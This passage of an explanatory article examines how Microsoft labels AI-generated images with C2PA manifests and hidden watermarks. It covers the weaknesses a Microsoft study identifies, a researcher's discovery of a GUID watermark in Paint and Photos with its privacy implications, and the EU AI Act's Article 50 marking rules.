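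The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the result as "only 20 out of 60", which is accurate but easy to mistake for a one-third success rate. Young and colleagues reasoned through the combinations instead of testing files, and caution that some outcomes are much more likely than others. For example, an untouched file from a generator that signs everything should give high confidence almost every time.

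The watermark route still needs an exact hash match, so it works when someone has removed the manifest but left the image data alone. It does not work after a screenshot or most of the other accidental losses described above.

### The lighthouse picture before and after stripping

Microsoft's public statements about Bing Image Creator describe a manifest and give no good evidence of a pixel watermark. Suppose, then, that the lighthouse picture has only a manifest. The study's reasoning gives these results, with a watermarked version for comparison:

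| What happened to the file | Manifest only | Manifest plus a watermark linked to a stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High confidence | High confidence |
| Someone removed the manifest but left the image data alone | No conclusion about provenance | High confidence |
| Someone took a screenshot, or a website re-encoded the image | No conclusion about provenance | Low confidence, if the watermark is still readable |

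If a picture has only a manifest, losing it takes the picture directly from the best result to the worst. Young and colleagues list "probable watermark removal" as a possible explanation for the worst result and recommend that a person review the file. But they assume the generator added a watermark. If Bing never added one, the reviewer has no damaged watermark to look for.

An investigator could still try AI detection software, which looks for traces a model has left in the image. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95 percent accurate on output from known generators, provided nobody has altered that output to evade detection. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70 percent on difficult tests. They also say that the better a detector performs, the more people trust it when it is wrong.

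### Real pictures that look fake, and fake ones that look real

Besides leaving viewers uninformed, as a missing credential does, a misleading credential can make them believe the opposite of the truth. Young and colleagues call attempts to mislead viewers in this way "reversal" attacks.

An attacker can discredit a genuine photograph without forging anything, by making a trivial edit with an AI tool. The tool correctly records that it used AI, and a checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" then makes the whole photograph look synthetic. Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show the edited area and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

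In the opposite case, an attacker removes the marks from an AI image and uses a stolen certificate to sign a statement that a camera took it. The signature is mathematically valid, so even a careful checker may accept the image until someone discovers the theft and updates the trust list.

An attacker can also use cruder methods, such as obtaining a certificate in a name that resembles a real organisation's or pasting a "Cr" icon onto a picture that has no credential. Signing on a personal computer is also risky because the owner controls the software and may be able to misuse the key. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, certificates can record how secure the signing environment is, but when Young and colleagues wrote, no guidance existed on how to show this to the public.

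In their third scenario, someone changes the date in a real photograph's unsigned metadata so that an old disaster appears to be happening now. A checker that ignores unsigned metadata would not display the false date. This is a good argument for LinkedIn's practice of ignoring it, even though the practice left Meta's AI images unlabeled in Indicator's March audit.

Because of these attacks, Young and colleagues advise public checking tools to show only high-confidence results and leave the weaker signals to investigators.

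Under this policy, if a deepfake spreads as a screenshot, the public would not see a readable watermark that may be the best available clue to its origin. Young and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between showing a little very reliable information and showing more that is less reliable. They also allow a tool to show lower-confidence results if it clearly distinguishes them from the others. That seems the better choice for AI images, provided the wording makes clear that the picture may have changed since the generator made it.

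MIT Technology Review wrote that Microsoft "hasn’t committed to following its own recommendations", as quoted in HIFA's *Microsoft has a new plan to prove what’s real* (2026), a post on a health-information forum. The study's wording is consistent with that account. Young and colleagues write that AI companies "should consider" combining manifests with watermarks, but they set no deadline for Bing Image Creator or any other Microsoft product.

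According to The Decoder, Horvitz told MIT Technology Review that he has to keep reminding lawmakers that the labels show where something came from, not whether it is true. The technology columnist Kurt Knutsson, in *Inside Microsoft’s AI content verification plan*, reports that experts think consistent labels could reduce deceptive posts without solving misinformation, and that rushed or inconsistent ones could erode trust. Microsoft analyzed 14 kinds of risk internally, including harassment, blackmail and phishing, and found that for some of them, each method would do little to reduce the harm.

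### The hidden identifier in Paint and Photos

In August 2026 Li, who works at the software company Vector 35, showed that Microsoft's Paint and Photos apps for Windows already add an invisible watermark to AI images. Li found the watermark by reverse-engineering the apps' code.

On Copilot+ PCs, which have chips designed for AI, Paint can generate an image on the user's computer, but it first sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the moderated prompt and a GUID, a 16-byte number that is in practice unique to that request. A model on the computer then makes the image, and Paint writes the GUID into the pixels. If this step fails, Paint reports an error instead of giving the user an unmarked image.

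The software adds a fixed byte and a checksum to the GUID to make a 144-bit message. It places every bit in the image at least three times, so a decoder may still recover the message if part of the image is damaged. Users can turn off Paint's visible watermark, a small Copilot logo, but that setting does not affect the hidden one.

CyberInsider reports that Li also reproduced the app's requests to the moderation server, so the evidence doesn't rest on the code alone. The discovery supports a warning in Microsoft's study that outsiders can more easily work out a watermarking method when the software runs on a user's device.

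The identifier could reconnect an image with a lost credential. Office Watch reports that the manifest contains the same identifier as the pixels. If Microsoft keeps a copy of each manifest under that identifier and lets people query the collection, software could read the identifier from a stripped image and retrieve the manifest, as in the study's watermark route.

The same number could also identify the user. *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, a security forum post by nicolaasjan, copies a news article that objects that Microsoft could in theory trace an image to a person if it records who sent each prompt. The article compares the watermark to the tracking that manufacturers once built into laser printers, which alarmed privacy advocates when it became public.

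This depends on what Microsoft stores, which can't be determined from the code on a user's computer. The GUID contains no name. As a reply in the forum thread points out, it identifies a request, and Microsoft can connect it to a person only if it also keeps a record of the account, device or internet address. Office Watch exaggerates when it tells users to treat every AI image from the two apps as signed with their name "in invisible ink". Most people who read the GUID would learn nothing about the user, but someone who makes a satirical image of a government may reasonably worry that a court will order Microsoft to identify them.

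Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* describes the visible and hidden marks more benignly, as merely ways to identify AI images, which may well be their purpose. Office Watch wants Microsoft to state how long it keeps the link between prompts and identifiers and who can look it up, and clear answers would settle much of the dispute.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft had already disclosed. The forum article says the company had mentioned the watermarking in its documentation for Paint and Photos, but gave no details. Office Watch found that the support page for Image Creator mentions the C2PA manifest, but not that the manifest's identifier is also in the pixels or that the moderation server issues this identifier.

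Li's evidence covers only Paint and Photos, so it does not show whether Copilot also hides an identifier. Microsoft says in its Microsoft 365 support pages that visible watermarks on Designer images are optional and that it adds metadata either way. It is still unclear whether Designer or Bing Image Creator also hides an identifier. This would be harder to investigate for Bing, which makes its images on Microsoft's servers, where outsiders cannot take apart the code.

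### What Article 50 requires

European law now gives Microsoft a strong reason to add a second mark to its images. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that they are AI-generated or manipulated. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people use their systems' output in the EU.

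The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Bing Image Creator and Designer both launched in 2023, so the December deadline, which has now passed, probably applied to them. Companies do not have to mark content from before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

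The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. A signed manifest is reliable while it stays in the file, and other companies' software can read it, but it is not very robust if a screenshot removes it.

The Act doesn't prescribe a technology, but companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice the Commission published in June 2026 must use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark (IPTC, 2026). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Code generally requires several techniques because no single one currently ensures compliance. Freshfields, another law firm, lists two exceptions, for closed physical products and for free-form text, and neither covers images from Bing Image Creator.

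The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* makes clear that the Code adds no obligations beyond the Act. A company that had not signed could therefore try to persuade regulators that a manifest was enough. Microsoft has a weaker case because it is on the Commission's list of signatories for AI providers, updated on 18 November 2026. If Bing Image Creator still adds only a manifest, Microsoft is not meeting the Code's requirement for two layers. Signing commits Microsoft to the requirement but does not show what the product now does.

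Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing the marks, and must preserve existing marks as far as feasible when their AI systems alter an image. They must give the public a free way to detect their content and, by 2 February 2027, let people find the right company's detector without trying each one.

Public detection may be hard to reconcile with the advice in Microsoft's study. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn how a watermark works by repeatedly querying its decoder. They want safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys in place before companies open their detectors to the public. They would also hide most low-confidence results from ordinary users. But a screenshot with a readable watermark gives a low-confidence result, and a public detector would be especially useful for such screenshots.
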